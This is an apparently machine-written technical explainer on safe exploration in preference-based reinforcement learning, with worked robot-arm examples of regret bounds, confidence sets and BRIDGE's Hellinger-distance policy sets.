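# Safe exploration within precomputed policy sets in preference-based reinforcement learning

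## What is preference-based reinforcement learning, and why can exploring in it be dangerous?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Usually a designer supplies a reward function, a formula that scores each step, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead compares two of the agent's attempts and picks the better one, and the agent has to work out from many such choices what the person wants. This is useful because good reward functions are hard to write. Small changes in the numbers can lead to very different behaviour, as Pacchiano, Saha and Lee note in *Dueling RL* (2021).

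A robot arm is learning to put a full cup on a kitchen shelf. Its owner would struggle to say how many points to take off for a spilled drop and how many to add for a saved second, but can easily watch two movements and pick the better one. However, the arm has to make both movements before the owner can compare them. Early on, it has learned very little, so some of its movements will be clumsy, and some may break the cup or hit the owner.

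### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe such a task as a finite-horizon Markov decision process. A *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next, here the angles of the joints and the position of the cup. An *action* is what the agent does in one step, such as turning a joint by two degrees. One attempt at the task is an *episode*, and "finite-horizon" means it lasts a fixed number of steps. "Markov" means the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action. These probabilities are called the *dynamics*, and the agent typically has to estimate them.

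A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Both the policy and the environment's dynamics can be random, so a single policy can produce many different trajectories. Much of the disagreement about what "safe" means stems from this variation.

### From choices to scores

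To learn from choices, the agent needs a model of how the judge makes them. The usual one starts with a *feature map*, a fixed function φ that summarises a trajectory τ as a short list of numbers. Each feature has a weight, and the weighted sum w·φ(τ) is the trajectory's score, its worth to the judge. The agent knows φ but not w. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, then turns a difference in scores into a probability of choice:

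P(judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = σ(w·(φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, which equals 1/2 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the first trajectory's score rises further above the second's.

Suppose the arm's two features are speed and smoothness, each between 0 and 1, and the owner's true weights are 1 for speed and 3 for smoothness. A slow, smooth movement with features (0.4, 0.9) scores 0.4 + 2.7 = 3.1. A fast, jerky one with features (0.9, 0.4) scores 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the owner picks the smooth movement 73% of the time. A single answer is therefore weak evidence. Real judges are noisier because they sometimes make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by assuming a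 10% chance that the person answers at random, which would lower the 73% to about 71%.

A policy has a score too, namely the average score of the trajectories it produces.

### Why the agent has to try bad behaviour

The arm has to explore because the formula contains only the *difference* between the two feature lists. Suppose it shows its owner the smooth movement (0.4, 0.9) and an equally smooth but faster one, (0.8, 0.9). The difference in smoothness is zero, so the owner's answer depends only on the weight of speed. Repeating this comparison would teach the arm nothing about how much smoothness matters, so it also has to show a jerkier movement.

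The arm faces a trade-off in choosing how much jerkier to make one of the movements. At the same speed, the owner picks the smoother movement 57% of the time when the gap in smoothness is 0.1, and 82% of the time when it is 0.5. By a standard calculation of statistical information, the arm would need about fifteen times as many comparisons with the smaller gap to estimate the weight equally well. Human answers are scarce, and *UBP2* (2026), on planning which preferences to gather, treats them as a limited budget for informative exploration. The agent therefore tends to favour pairs with a strong contrast, in which one movement is often bad.

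One way to avoid this danger is to ask the judge only about behaviour that has already been recorded. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes a method that searches a stored dataset for the pairs of behaviours whose comparison would most reduce uncertainty about the judge's reward function. The agent doesn't have to try anything new in the kitchen, but what it learns depends on what the recordings cover.

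It helps to have a measure of what exploration costs. In each round the agent runs two policies, π¹ and π², and Pacchiano and colleagues define its *regret* for that round as the shortfall of their average score s from the score of the best policy, π*:

regret in one round = s(π*) − (s(π¹) + s(π²))/2

If the best policy scores 3.5 and the arm tries policies that score 3.1 and 2.1, the regret for that round is 0.9, the average of the two shortfalls, 0.4 and 1.4. Total regret is the sum over all rounds. If it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, for instance in proportion to the square root of that number, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This is what "the agent learns" usually means formally.

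The agent also has to keep track of what it does not yet know. It does this with a *confidence set*, which it computes from data and which contains the true object with at least a stated probability, say 95%. Suppose the owner compares the two equally smooth movements 100 times and picks the faster one 60 times. The true rate then plausibly lies between 50% and 70%, which corresponds to a weight on speed between 0 and about 2, and the set includes every weight in that range. The weight on smoothness could still be almost anything, so the set is a long strip, narrow in the speed direction and very wide in the smoothness direction. In the general case, Pacchiano and colleagues use an ellipsoid, which is narrow in the directions where the agent has compared many contrasting pairs. They also assume a known upper limit on the size of w.

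The 95% is how often the procedure produces a set that contains the true value, and it holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation do, including the choice model. The same idea works for other unknowns. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) keep a set of plausible dynamics models in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, and a confidence set can also consist of policies.

### Two meanings of "unsafe"

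Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy which starts from scratch can damage hardware or user trust long before it has gathered enough experience to learn. Damaging hardware and losing users' trust are different risks, but the word "unsafe" is used for both.

The first worry is that a movement has low value to the judge. For example, the owner dislikes a jerky movement that spills some water, so it adds to the regret. The other worry is that a movement breaches a limit, such as a cap on how often or how hard the arm may strike anything. A movement can have either problem without the other. A fast, smooth movement that knocks against the owner's elbow on its way to the shelf can have the features (0.8, 0.9), which give it the top score and no regret, because neither feature records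 the contact. A very slow, hesitant movement has high regret but hurts nobody.

Adding a contact feature with a large negative weight would help, but a score always allows trade-offs, so enough speed would still make up for a little contact. The agent would also have to learn the size of the weight from comparisons, some of which would have to include contact.

The standard alternative is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or constrained MDP, which adds a cost for each step and a limit d to the ordinary process. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d. Wendl and colleagues point out that keeping reward and cost separate stops an agent from achieving high reward by behaving harmfully. They add that poor performance is tolerable during learning, but the cost limit has to hold in every episode.

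The same split appears in work on language models. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats helpfulness as the quantity to maximise and harmlessness as a set of thresholds, and has people judge the two separately.

### Three strengths of guarantee

Even with an agreed cost and limit, "the agent stays safe while it learns" can mean several things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write the constraint alone. For an exploring agent, three levels of safety matter most. *Average safety* means that the cost, averaged over all of training, is within the limit. *Per-policy safety* means that every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. *Per-trajectory safety* means that every episode's cost is within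 the limit.

Let the limit be one contact per episode, and compare three arms:

| Arm | What happens during training | Average safety | Per-policy safety | Per-trajectory safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Policies alternate between 0 and 2 expected contacts | Yes | No | No |
| B | Under every policy, 1 episode in 10 has ten contacts and the rest have none | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Every episode has exactly one contact | Yes | Yes | Yes |

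Arm A is less contrived than it looks, because many popular algorithms for constrained MDPs can also swing back and forth across the limit. They penalize cost, raising the penalty after a breach and lowering it when there is room to spare. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) shows that the guarantees then known for this class of algorithm add up violations with their signs, so that an overly cautious episode cancels a dangerous one. An algorithm can therefore be unsafe every second episode and still have a summed violation of zero. The distinction between sums that allow such cancellation and sums that do not goes back to *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni and colleagues, 2020). Counted without cancellation, arm A has a total violation of 50 after 100 episodes. That may not matter for wear on a joint, which averages out,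 but it matters a great deal for collisions, because driving very carefully tomorrow does not undo a crash today.

Most recent work on safe exploration aims for per-policy safety. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove it for their method under assumptions about the dynamics. They note that their limit applies to the expected cost, so a particular episode may exceed it. Their result also holds only "with high probability", so there is a separate chance that the learning process as a whole goes wrong.

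Some algorithms try out slightly altered copies of the current policy to find out which direction of change improves it. Chen and colleagues require these copies to meet the limits as well as the main sequence of policies, since people see what the copies produce.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, show how much per-policy and per-trajectory safety can differ. In their example, the agent can repeatedly go left, earning one unit of reward and causing one unit of damage each time, or go right, which ends the episode. If expected damage may be at most 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its average damage is exactly 5, but about a third of its episodes exceed 5 and roughly one in seven exceeds 10. If no episode may exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. This policy must track the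 damage so far, which an ordinary policy that looks only at the current state cannot do.

A limit on the *probability* of an accident in an episode falls between these levels. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. For example, arms B and C both average one contact per episode, but B has an accident in 10% of episodes and C in all of them. Still, the chance of at least one contact is never greater than the expected number of contacts, so a limit of 0.01 expected contacts ensures that at most 1% of episodes contain any, while a limit of one allows contact in every episode.

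### Imitation first, preferences second

Christiano and colleagues applied preference learning to large problems without any demonstrations. People compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and the system fitted several reward predictors to their choices with the Bradley-Terry model. It then showed people the pairs for which the predictions differed most. This rule was rough and made results worse on some tasks. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough, and people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of their time. But these experiments used only Atari games and a physics simulator, where a bad attempt does no harm.

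On real equipment, it is natural to start with demonstrations from someone who already knows how to do the task. *Behavioural cloning* fits a policy to these demonstrations by supervised learning. From the available policies, it selects the one that gives the demonstrator's recorded actions the highest probability. If the demonstrator moved slowly in 8 out of 10 visits to some state, and nothing else restricts the fit, the cloned policy moves slowly there with probability 0.8. The agent gets a sensible initial policy without having tried anything itself. However, the demonstrations give little guidance in states the demonstrator never visited, and some behaviour is too hard for a person to demonstrate.

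Preferences can then improve on the clone. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, popularised this order with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They first trained the model to imitate human-written demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. They then collected human rankings of model outputs on about 33,000 prompts, fitted a reward model to the rankings, and used it to train the imitating model further. Most of the comparisons involved outputs from models trained only to imitate, so people were mainly judging behaviour close to the demonstrations.

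Macuglia and colleagues keep the same order but explicitly require their agent to stay close to the demonstrator. Before exploration begins, the agent computes a set of policies around the cloned policy, and during the preference stage it may use only policies from that set.

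## How does an agent explore from preferences when no policy is ruled out in advance?

The most direct approach starts with every policy allowed and uses the judge's answers to narrow the choice. Pacchiano and colleagues developed such an algorithm. In each round, the agent estimates the judge's weights w, discards the policies that can no longer plausibly be the best, runs two of the rest, and asks the judge to compare the results. In the simpler version, the agent already knows the dynamics, so it can calculate the average features φ(π) of any policy π without running it and only has to learn w.

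### One round of the algorithm

The agent estimates the weights by *regularised maximum likelihood*. It looks for the weight vector w that makes the owner's answers so far most probable, but subtracts a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², from the log-likelihood. The penalty grows with the vector's length ‖w‖. Without it, a small number of answers can lead to extreme weights. If the owner has answered once and picked the smoother movement, a weight of 10 on smoothness makes that answer more probable than a weight of 3 does, and a weight of 100 makes it more probable still. If the fitted vector is still longer than the known upper limit W, the agent *projects* it, replacing it with the vector of length at most W whose predictions for the past comparisons are closest to those of the original fit. The final estimate is written ŵ.

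The agent also needs to know how far off ŵ may be, and in which directions. For this it keeps a *data matrix*:

V = κλI + Σ x xᵀ

Here x is the difference between the two feature lists in a past comparison, the sum runs over all past comparisons, I is the identity matrix, and κ is a constant explained below. V is large in the directions where the agent has already compared strong contrasts, which is why the confidence ellipsoid is narrow there. The ellipsoid consists of all weights w for which

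√((w − ŵ)ᵀ V (w − ŵ)) ≤ 2κβ

where β grows very slowly with the number of answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, the true weights lie inside it in every round.

Now the agent can judge policies. For two policies π and π′ whose average features differ by x, their uncertainty is

u(π, π′) = √(xᵀ V⁻¹ x)

which is large if they differ in directions that the agent has hardly tested. Policy π stays in the *online confidence set* if, against every rival π′,

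ŵ·(φ(π) − φ(π′)) + γ u(π, π′) ≥ 0

The first term is the estimated lead of π over its rival, and the second is an allowance for error. The agent discards a policy only if some rival beats it by more than the allowance. The agent builds V for this test from the policies' average features, but the owner saw two particular trajectories. The multiplier γ is somewhat larger than 2κβ to cover this difference. The agent then runs the pair of policies in the set with the largest u, gets one answer and starts again.

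### What one answer can rule out

Suppose the arm has the four policies in the table below. The owner's true weights are still 1 for speed and 3 for smoothness, so the brisk policy is best, with a score of 3.0, just ahead of the careful one with 2.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, V starts as the identity matrix, λ is 0.1 and γ is 2. The arm first compares the careful and rushed policies, because they are furthest apart. The owner picks the careful one, which happens 85% of the time. The fitted weights are then about −1.06 for speed and 1.22 for smoothness.

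| Policy | Features (speed, smoothness) | Estimated score | Behind the careful policy by | Allowance γu | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.88 | – | – | Stays |
| Brisk | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.66 | Stays |
| Sloppy | (0.7, 0.3) | −0.38 | 1.26 | 1.07 | Removed |
| Rushed | (0.9, 0.1) | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.46 | Removed |

One answer removes two policies, including the sloppy one, which the arm never ran. The estimate for speed has the wrong sign because the careful movement was both slower and smoother, and a single answer can't show which of the two the owner liked. Without the allowance, the arm would have dropped the brisk policy, which is the best one. Instead, it keeps the brisk policy and next compares it with the careful one, which differs mainly in speed.

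However, a γ of 2 is too small for any guarantee. In the 15% of cases where the owner picks the rushed movement, the same calculation removes every policy except the rushed one. The guarantee requires a much larger γ to make such errors unlikely. With two features, upper limits of 1 on the lengths of both the feature and weight vectors, δ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the formula of Pacchiano and colleagues gives a γ of about 197. The agent then can't discard a single policy before roughly round 9,700, even if every comparison has the strongest possible contrast. Shrinking the set sooner requires a smaller γ, for which the guarantee no longer applies.

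### Why compare the most uncertain pair?

The agent limits its total regret by running the two policies it knows least about.

As long as the true weights are inside the ellipsoid, the best policy π* stays in the set. Its true lead over any rival is never negative, and the estimated lead is wrong by at most γu. Now take π¹, one of the two policies that the agent runs. It passed the test too, so its estimated score is at most γu(π*, π¹) below that of π*, and the estimate may be off by the same amount again. Its true shortfall is therefore at most 2γu(π*, π¹). But π* and π¹ were themselves a possible pair, and the agent chose the pair with the largest uncertainty, so u(π*, π¹) can't be larger than u(π¹, π²). The same holds for π², which gives

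regret in one round ≤ 2γ u(π¹, π²)

So a round can only be costly if the agent is also very unsure about the pair, and then it has a lot to learn from the answer. Each comparison adds to V, which lowers the uncertainty of similar pairs later. With a single feature, a V that starts at 1 and a difference of 1 in every comparison, the uncertainty in round t is 1/√t. These values add up to about 19 over 100 rounds and about 199 over 10,000, so a hundred times as many rounds cost only about ten times as much regret. For d features, with B as the upper limit on the length of a feature vector, the bound after T rounds is

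total regret ≤ 2γ √(2dT log(1 + TB/d))

Since γ itself grows with the square root of d, the bound is roughly proportional to d√T. Doubling d, the number of features, roughly doubles the bound because the agent has twice as many directions to test.

The constant κ also enters through γ. It is the inverse of the logistic curve's smallest slope within the permitted range. The slope is 1/4 when two trajectories have equal scores, which gives a κ of 4. If scores can differ by as much as 10, κ is above 22,000. With a gap that large, the judge picks the worse trajectory only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so thousands of answers could look the same whether the gap is 10 or 12.

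*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) studies the simpler case of *dueling bandits*, where the agent compares single options and there are no states. Several earlier methods for linear scores have regret bounds proportional to κd√T in this setting. One of them, by Saha (2021), also keeps a set of plausible winners and compares the most informative pair. The new algorithm, GINOP, chooses the pair with the highest sum of estimated values and uncertainty. Its bound still contains κ, but only in a term that matters less as the number of rounds grows. This makes κ much less of a concern for bandits, but the proof doesn't cover tasks with many steps.

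### No protection at the start

A bound on total regret does not limit what happens in any one round, and the first round is the worst case. Before the agent receives any answers, ŵ is zero, so no policy has an estimated lead over any other. The allowance is never negative, so every policy passes the test, however harmful it is. The agent then runs the two policies whose average features are furthest apart.

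If the example had a fifth policy that swings the cup across the kitchen at full speed, with features (1, 0), the arm would run it in the first round because it is further from the careful policy than the rushed one is. The owner's answer may help to remove it later, but the cup may already have broken. With the large γ that the theory requires, the arm could run it many more times. If its harm doesn't show up in the features, the owner's answers may never remove it. Macuglia and colleagues use the same loop but start with a smaller set of policies.

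The problem gets worse when the agent doesn't know the dynamics either. In this version, the agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state and computes a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the count. The bonus makes a policy harder to discard and more likely to be in the next pair. The agent therefore tends to choose policies that lead to states it has rarely visited, before anyone knows whether those states are safe. The regret bound still grows with √T, but it now also depends on the number of states and actions.

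### More general and more practical methods

Later work has dropped some of these assumptions and made the search cheaper, but the three methods below have no limit on harm.

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that the score be a weighted sum of features. Its algorithm, PbOP, works with any given class of functions that map two trajectories to a probability of choice. It assumes only that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. The agent keeps every function whose predictions for past comparisons are close to those of the best fit, and it keeps a similar set of models of the dynamics. The uncertainty of a pair of policies is the largest disagreement about that pair between any two of the remaining functions. As before, the agent keeps every policy that could still be the best and runs the most uncertain pair.

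PbOP's regret again grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The bound depends on the complexity of the function classes and no longer on the number of states, which matters for a robot whose states are camera images. Chen, Zhong and colleagues also prove that every algorithm must have regret of at least this order on some linear problems, so a better rule for choosing pairs can't eliminate the regret from exploring. PbOP has the same weakness at the start as the original algorithm, and they acknowledge that it is computationally inefficient.

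Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the most uncertain pair of policies is hard to find. An ordinary reward adds up step by step, so a planner can work backwards from the end of the episode. The distance between two policies' average features doesn't split into steps, and maximising it is intractable even in small problems with known dynamics.

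Their method, RPO, replaces the search with a random draw. The agent draws a guess for w from a normal distribution centered on its estimate, with more spread in poorly tested directions. It then trains a policy for that guess with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and has the judge compare one trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy. The regret bound is proportional to √(κd³T), which is worse than Pacchiano and colleagues' bound by a factor of √d but better by a factor of √κ.

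In tests on a simulated cart that balances a pole, RPO performed nearly as well as a standard algorithm with access to the true reward. RPO used at most 150 comparisons, while the standard algorithm read the reward about 4.9 million times. A program generated the answers from the true reward, so the tests give little evidence of how well RPO would work with human judges. The regret also counts only the policies that the agent submits for comparison, and leaves out the trial and error in the training between them, which is harmless in a simulator but could break things in a kitchen. A second version of RPO ignores the current estimate when it draws its guesses and explores as widely as it can. It ends with a good policy but performed poorly during training in the tests, as the theory predicts.

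*UBP2* does much of its trial and error inside a learned model. At each step, the agent imagines hundreds of action sequences, scores them, carries out the first action of the best one and then plans again. The score includes a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the long-term value, so an unfamiliar plan can beat a familiar one even though it may be less safe. Total regret provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the planner is perfect and the uncertainty estimates are accurate, among other conditions. The proof uses a different kind of model from the neural networks in the experiments.

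On ten simulated manipulation tasks with simulated judges, the planner's success rate averaged 76% during training. With neither the bonuses nor its rule for choosing comparisons, it averaged 63%. Two methods that don't plan averaged about 61%.

*UBP2* also tests the obvious way to make such an agent cautious, which is to turn the bonus into a penalty after training. Success fell from 78% to 31% at opening a drawer and from 86% to 51% at pressing the button on a coffee machine, though it barely changed at opening a tap. *UBP2* suggests that the uncertainty estimates are useful for exploration but may not be a reliable measure of risk. The test did not measure accidents, so the penalty may still have prevented some harm. But a movement's familiarity does not determine whether it is dangerous, so there is little reason to expect that avoiding uncertainty alone would keep the arm safe.

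## How is a set of allowed policies computed before exploration begins?

Macuglia and colleagues presented the algorithm BRIDGE (Bounded Regret with Imitation Data and Guided Exploration) at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its first stage uses only recorded demonstrations. The agent clones the demonstrator's policy and fits a model of the dynamics to the same recordings. It then allows every policy that the model predicts would behave much like the clone. These policies form the *offline confidence set*, which contains the demonstrator's own policy with at least a chosen probability.

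### Fitting the policy and the dynamics

Suppose the agent has n recorded episodes of H steps each. The probability of a recorded trajectory is a product of many factors, and its logarithm is a sum:

log P(τ) = log P(s₁) + Σ log π(aₕ | sₕ) + Σ log P(sₕ₊₁ | sₕ, aₕ)

The first sum depends only on the policy π and the second only on the dynamics P, so the agent can fit each separately. Maximising the first sum over all demonstrations gives the cloned policy. This is the behavioural cloning described earlier, often called log-loss cloning because of the logarithm. Maximising the second sum gives the dynamics model, and with a finite number of states this only requires counting transitions. If the cup tilted after 5% of the recorded slow movements, the fitted probability of tilting after a slow movement is 5%.

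How close is the clone to the demonstrator? The answer is easiest to derive for *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Take a candidate policy that would depart from the demonstrator's behaviour in a share p of episodes. It matches one recorded episode with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If there are |Π| candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad matches every recording is at most |Π|e^(−pn). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone satisfies

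p ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n

For example, an arm with three states and two actions has 2³ = 8 deterministic policies. After 100 demonstrations, with δ = 0.05, the cloned policy differs from the demonstrator in at most 5.1% of episodes.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved a bound of this form that also covers random policies, with a distance between probability distributions in place of p. The bound requires *realisability*, which here means that the demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) restates the bound and adds a version in which the squared distance, averaged over possible datasets, is at most of the order of log(n|Π|)/n.

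The length of the episode doesn't appear in the bound, which is surprising because a clone that makes one early mistake can end up in states the demonstrator never visited and keep making mistakes until the episode ends. Older analyses counted mistakes per step and allowed for one mistake leading to more, so when every step could earn up to one unit of reward, their bound on the lost reward grew with the square of the episode's length. Foster and colleagues instead count the episodes that contain any mistake. If the clone departs from a deterministic demonstrator in 5% of episodes, it loses at most 5% of the range of possible total rewards, however badly those episodes go. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's relative shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode.

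The episode length affects the limit on p again if the policy may use a different rule at every step. With three steps, the small arm then has 2⁹ = 512 candidate policies, and the limit on p rises from 5.1% to 9.2%. Matching the demonstrator is also harder if the demonstrator's policy is random. The bound on lost reward then generally shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

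### Measuring the distance between two policies

BRIDGE compares policies by the trajectories they produce. Its measure is the *Hellinger distance* D, which for two probability distributions P and Q over trajectories is

D(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(P(τ) Q(τ)))

where the sum runs over all trajectories. If P and Q are identical, the sum is 1 and the distance is 0. If they have no trajectory in common, the sum is 0 and the distance is 1. Foster and colleagues use a squared distance that is twice as large, so their limit of 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n becomes log(|Π|/δ)/n on BRIDGE's scale.

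Suppose an episode can end in only two ways, with the cup upright or with a spill. One policy spills 20% of the time and the other spills 50% of the time. The sum is √(0.8 × 0.5) + √(0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.949, so the squared distance is about 1 − 0.949 = 0.051 and the distance is about 0.23.

The square roots make the measure sensitive to rare outcomes. A policy that never spills and one that spills 1% of the time are 0.071 apart, while policies that spill 50% and 51% of the time are only 0.007 apart. This sensitivity is useful for a safety method, but the measure doesn't distinguish rare improvements from rare accidents.

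For two deterministic policies under the same dynamics, the formula becomes much simpler. If the policies agree in every state on a trajectory where they have to act, both give that trajectory the same probability. If they disagree anywhere on it, at least one of them can't produce it, and its term in the sum is zero. The sum is therefore the probability of an episode without disagreement, so

D² = the probability that an episode reaches a state where the two policies choose different actions

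It doesn't matter which policy runs the episode, because the two behave identically until they first disagree. Foster and colleagues use the same symmetry in their proof for deterministic demonstrators to switch from the states the clone visits to those the demonstrator visits without adding a factor for episode length.

### Calculating the distance without listing trajectories

Ten states and 50 steps allow up to 10⁵⁰ sequences of states, far too many to add up one by one. Macuglia and colleagues instead keep one number per state, namely the probability that the episode is now in that state and has met no disagreement so far. Let xₜ be the row of these numbers after t steps. It starts as the probabilities of the initial states, and each step multiplies it by a matrix M:

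xₜ₊₁ = xₜM, where M(s, s′) = P̂(s′ | s, π(s)) if the two policies agree in state s, and 0 otherwise

Here P̂ is the fitted dynamics model. After H steps, D² is 1 minus the sum of the row's entries. In its appendix, the BRIDGE paper writes the product in the reverse order, with xₜ as a column, which is correct only if M is transposed. For stochastic policies, each entry of M becomes the sum over actions a of √(π₁(a | s) π₂(a | s)) P̂(s′ | s, a).

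For example, an arm moving a cup to a shelf might have three states: lifting the cup, cup tilted, and cup at the shelf. It can move slowly or fast, and an episode has three steps. The clone always moves slowly. Under the fitted model, a slow movement while lifting has a 60% chance of leaving the arm still lifting, a 5% chance of tilting the cup and a 35% chance of getting it to the shelf. If the cup is tilted, a slow movement has a 50% chance of righting it, which returns the arm to lifting, and otherwise leaves it tilted. A cup at the shelf stays there.

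Now compare the clone with a policy that is the same except that it moves fast when the cup is tilted. The row of M for the tilted state contains only zeros, and the calculation runs as follows:

| | Lifting | Tilted | At the shelf | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After step 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| After step 3 | 0.216 | 0.018 | 0.686 | 0.92 |

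The policies disagree on how the arm should act in the tilted state, so the 0.05 probability of being there disappears in the second step and the 0.03 in the third. The final 0.018 still counts as agreement because no action follows. The squared distance is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, so the distance is 0.28, and 8% of episodes reach a disagreement.

The distance calculation doesn't use the outcome of moving *fast* with a tilted cup, so the agent needs no data on that action. For the same reason, the agent can't tell from the distance whether the action is harmless or throws the cup across the room.

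### How far from the clone may a policy be?

The agent allows every policy whose distance from the clone, under the fitted model, is at most a certain radius. The radius has to be large enough to cover the errors in both fits, because otherwise the demonstrator's own policy could fall outside. With S states and A actions, Theorem 4.2 of Macuglia and colleagues sets it at

radius = α/√n + (β/√n) · (1 + √(H · (1 + 2α/(γ_min √n))))

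where α = √(4S log(2A/δ)) and β = √(4S²A log(2nH/δ))

The term with α alone covers the error in the cloned policy. The clone needs one correct action per state, so α² is roughly proportional to the number of states. The terms with β cover errors in the dynamics model, which are usually larger because there are about S²A separate probabilities to estimate. In the bracket, the 1 covers these errors in states the demonstrator visits, and the square root covers them in states the clone visits.

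The appendix derives both constants with a 6 where the theorem has a 4. The discrepancy in the policy term does not affect the result's validity, because a 1 would be enough there by the counting argument for deterministic policies.

The *minimum visitation probability* γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability, across all steps of the episode, that the demonstrator produces a particular combination of state and action at a given step. In the example, a slow demonstrator has a 5% chance of holding a tilted cup at the second step, and it does nothing rarer, so γ_min is 0.05. A requirement on γ_min is weaker than a common one in offline reinforcement learning, that the recordings cover every combination of state and action.

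However, γ_min can be very small in a realistic task. If the demonstrator may produce any of 1,000 combinations at some step, γ_min can't be larger than 0.001. The agent also doesn't know γ_min. Macuglia and colleagues describe the radius as computable from the offline data and the fitted models, but γ_min depends on the demonstrator's true behaviour and the true dynamics, so somebody has to estimate or assume it. The recordings alone can't rule out an even rarer situation that never came up.

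With 100,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.1, the radius for the three-state arm is 0.38. The agent can then check all eight policies:

| Policy | Squared distance from the clone | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow (the clone) | 0 | 0 | Allowed |
| Fast only when tilted | 0.08 | 0.28 | Allowed |
| Fast only at the shelf | 0.56 | 0.75 | Excluded |
| Fast when tilted and at the shelf | 0.64 | 0.80 | Excluded |
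| The four policies that are fast while lifting | 1 | 1 | Excluded |

The distance depends on how often a disagreement occurs, so the set constrains behavior less in rare situations than in common ones. For example, a policy can do anything with a tilted cup and stay in the set, because the cup is rarely tilted.

It is also odd that the second policy stays in the set. If the demonstrator always moves slowly, the 100,000 recordings show it doing so with a tilted cup about 10,000 times, and for a deterministic demonstrator, one such recording would be enough to rule the policy out. The policy stays because membership depends only on overall distance from the clone, not on which recorded actions a policy contradicts, and the radius allows for the worst case. Even a radius this large requires very many demonstrations. With 1,000, the formula gives a radius above 1, which excludes nothing.

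### Why the demonstrator is probably in the set

The proof has to show that the demonstrator's policy π* lies within the radius of the clone when both run in the fitted model. The agent can't measure this distance directly, since it doesn't know π*. But the Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality, by which a direct route is never longer than a detour. This is why the radius limits D and not D². The proof takes a detour through the true dynamics:

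| What changes | What stays the same | Limit on the distance | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true dynamics replace the fitted model | The demonstrator acts | β/√n | 0.11 |
| The clone replaces the demonstrator | The true dynamics | α/√n | 0.02 |
| The fitted model replaces the true dynamics | The clone acts | (β/√n) · √(HC) | 0.25 |

The first two limits follow from general maximum likelihood theory. The demonstrations record the demonstrator acting under the true dynamics, so both fits should be accurate for the episodes the demonstrator tends to produce.

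The last limit is harder to obtain because the clone may visit some situations more often than the demonstrator does. If the model is inaccurate in those situations, an error that is small on the demonstrator's path can be large on the clone's. The *concentrability coefficient* C measures how much the error can grow. To define it, we compare the clone's probability of producing a state-action pair at a given step with the demonstrator's. C is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second, over all steps and all pairs the demonstrator may produce.

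A bound on C follows from the closeness of the two policies. If the squared distance between their trajectory distributions is at most R, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √2 · √R, which the proof rounds up to 2√R. The demonstrator's probability is at least γ_min, so the ratio is at most

C ≤ 1 + 2√R/γ_min

In the example, √R is 0.021, so a situation that the demonstrator meets 5% of the time can come up at most 9.2% of the time for the clone, a ratio of 1.84. If γ_min were 0.001, the bound on this ratio would be 43. The factor H comes from converting between whole-episode and single-step errors. The proof first splits the model's error into steps to compare how often the two policies visit each situation, and the single-step errors can add up to much more than the whole-episode error.

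This part of the argument has two gaps. The conversion is valid only if the model's errors are already fairly small, which Macuglia and colleagues describe as typical of good estimators. The ratio also covers only actions the demonstrator sometimes takes. If the clone takes an action that the demonstrator never takes in that state, the recordings contain no information about its outcome, and C doesn't limit the resulting error.

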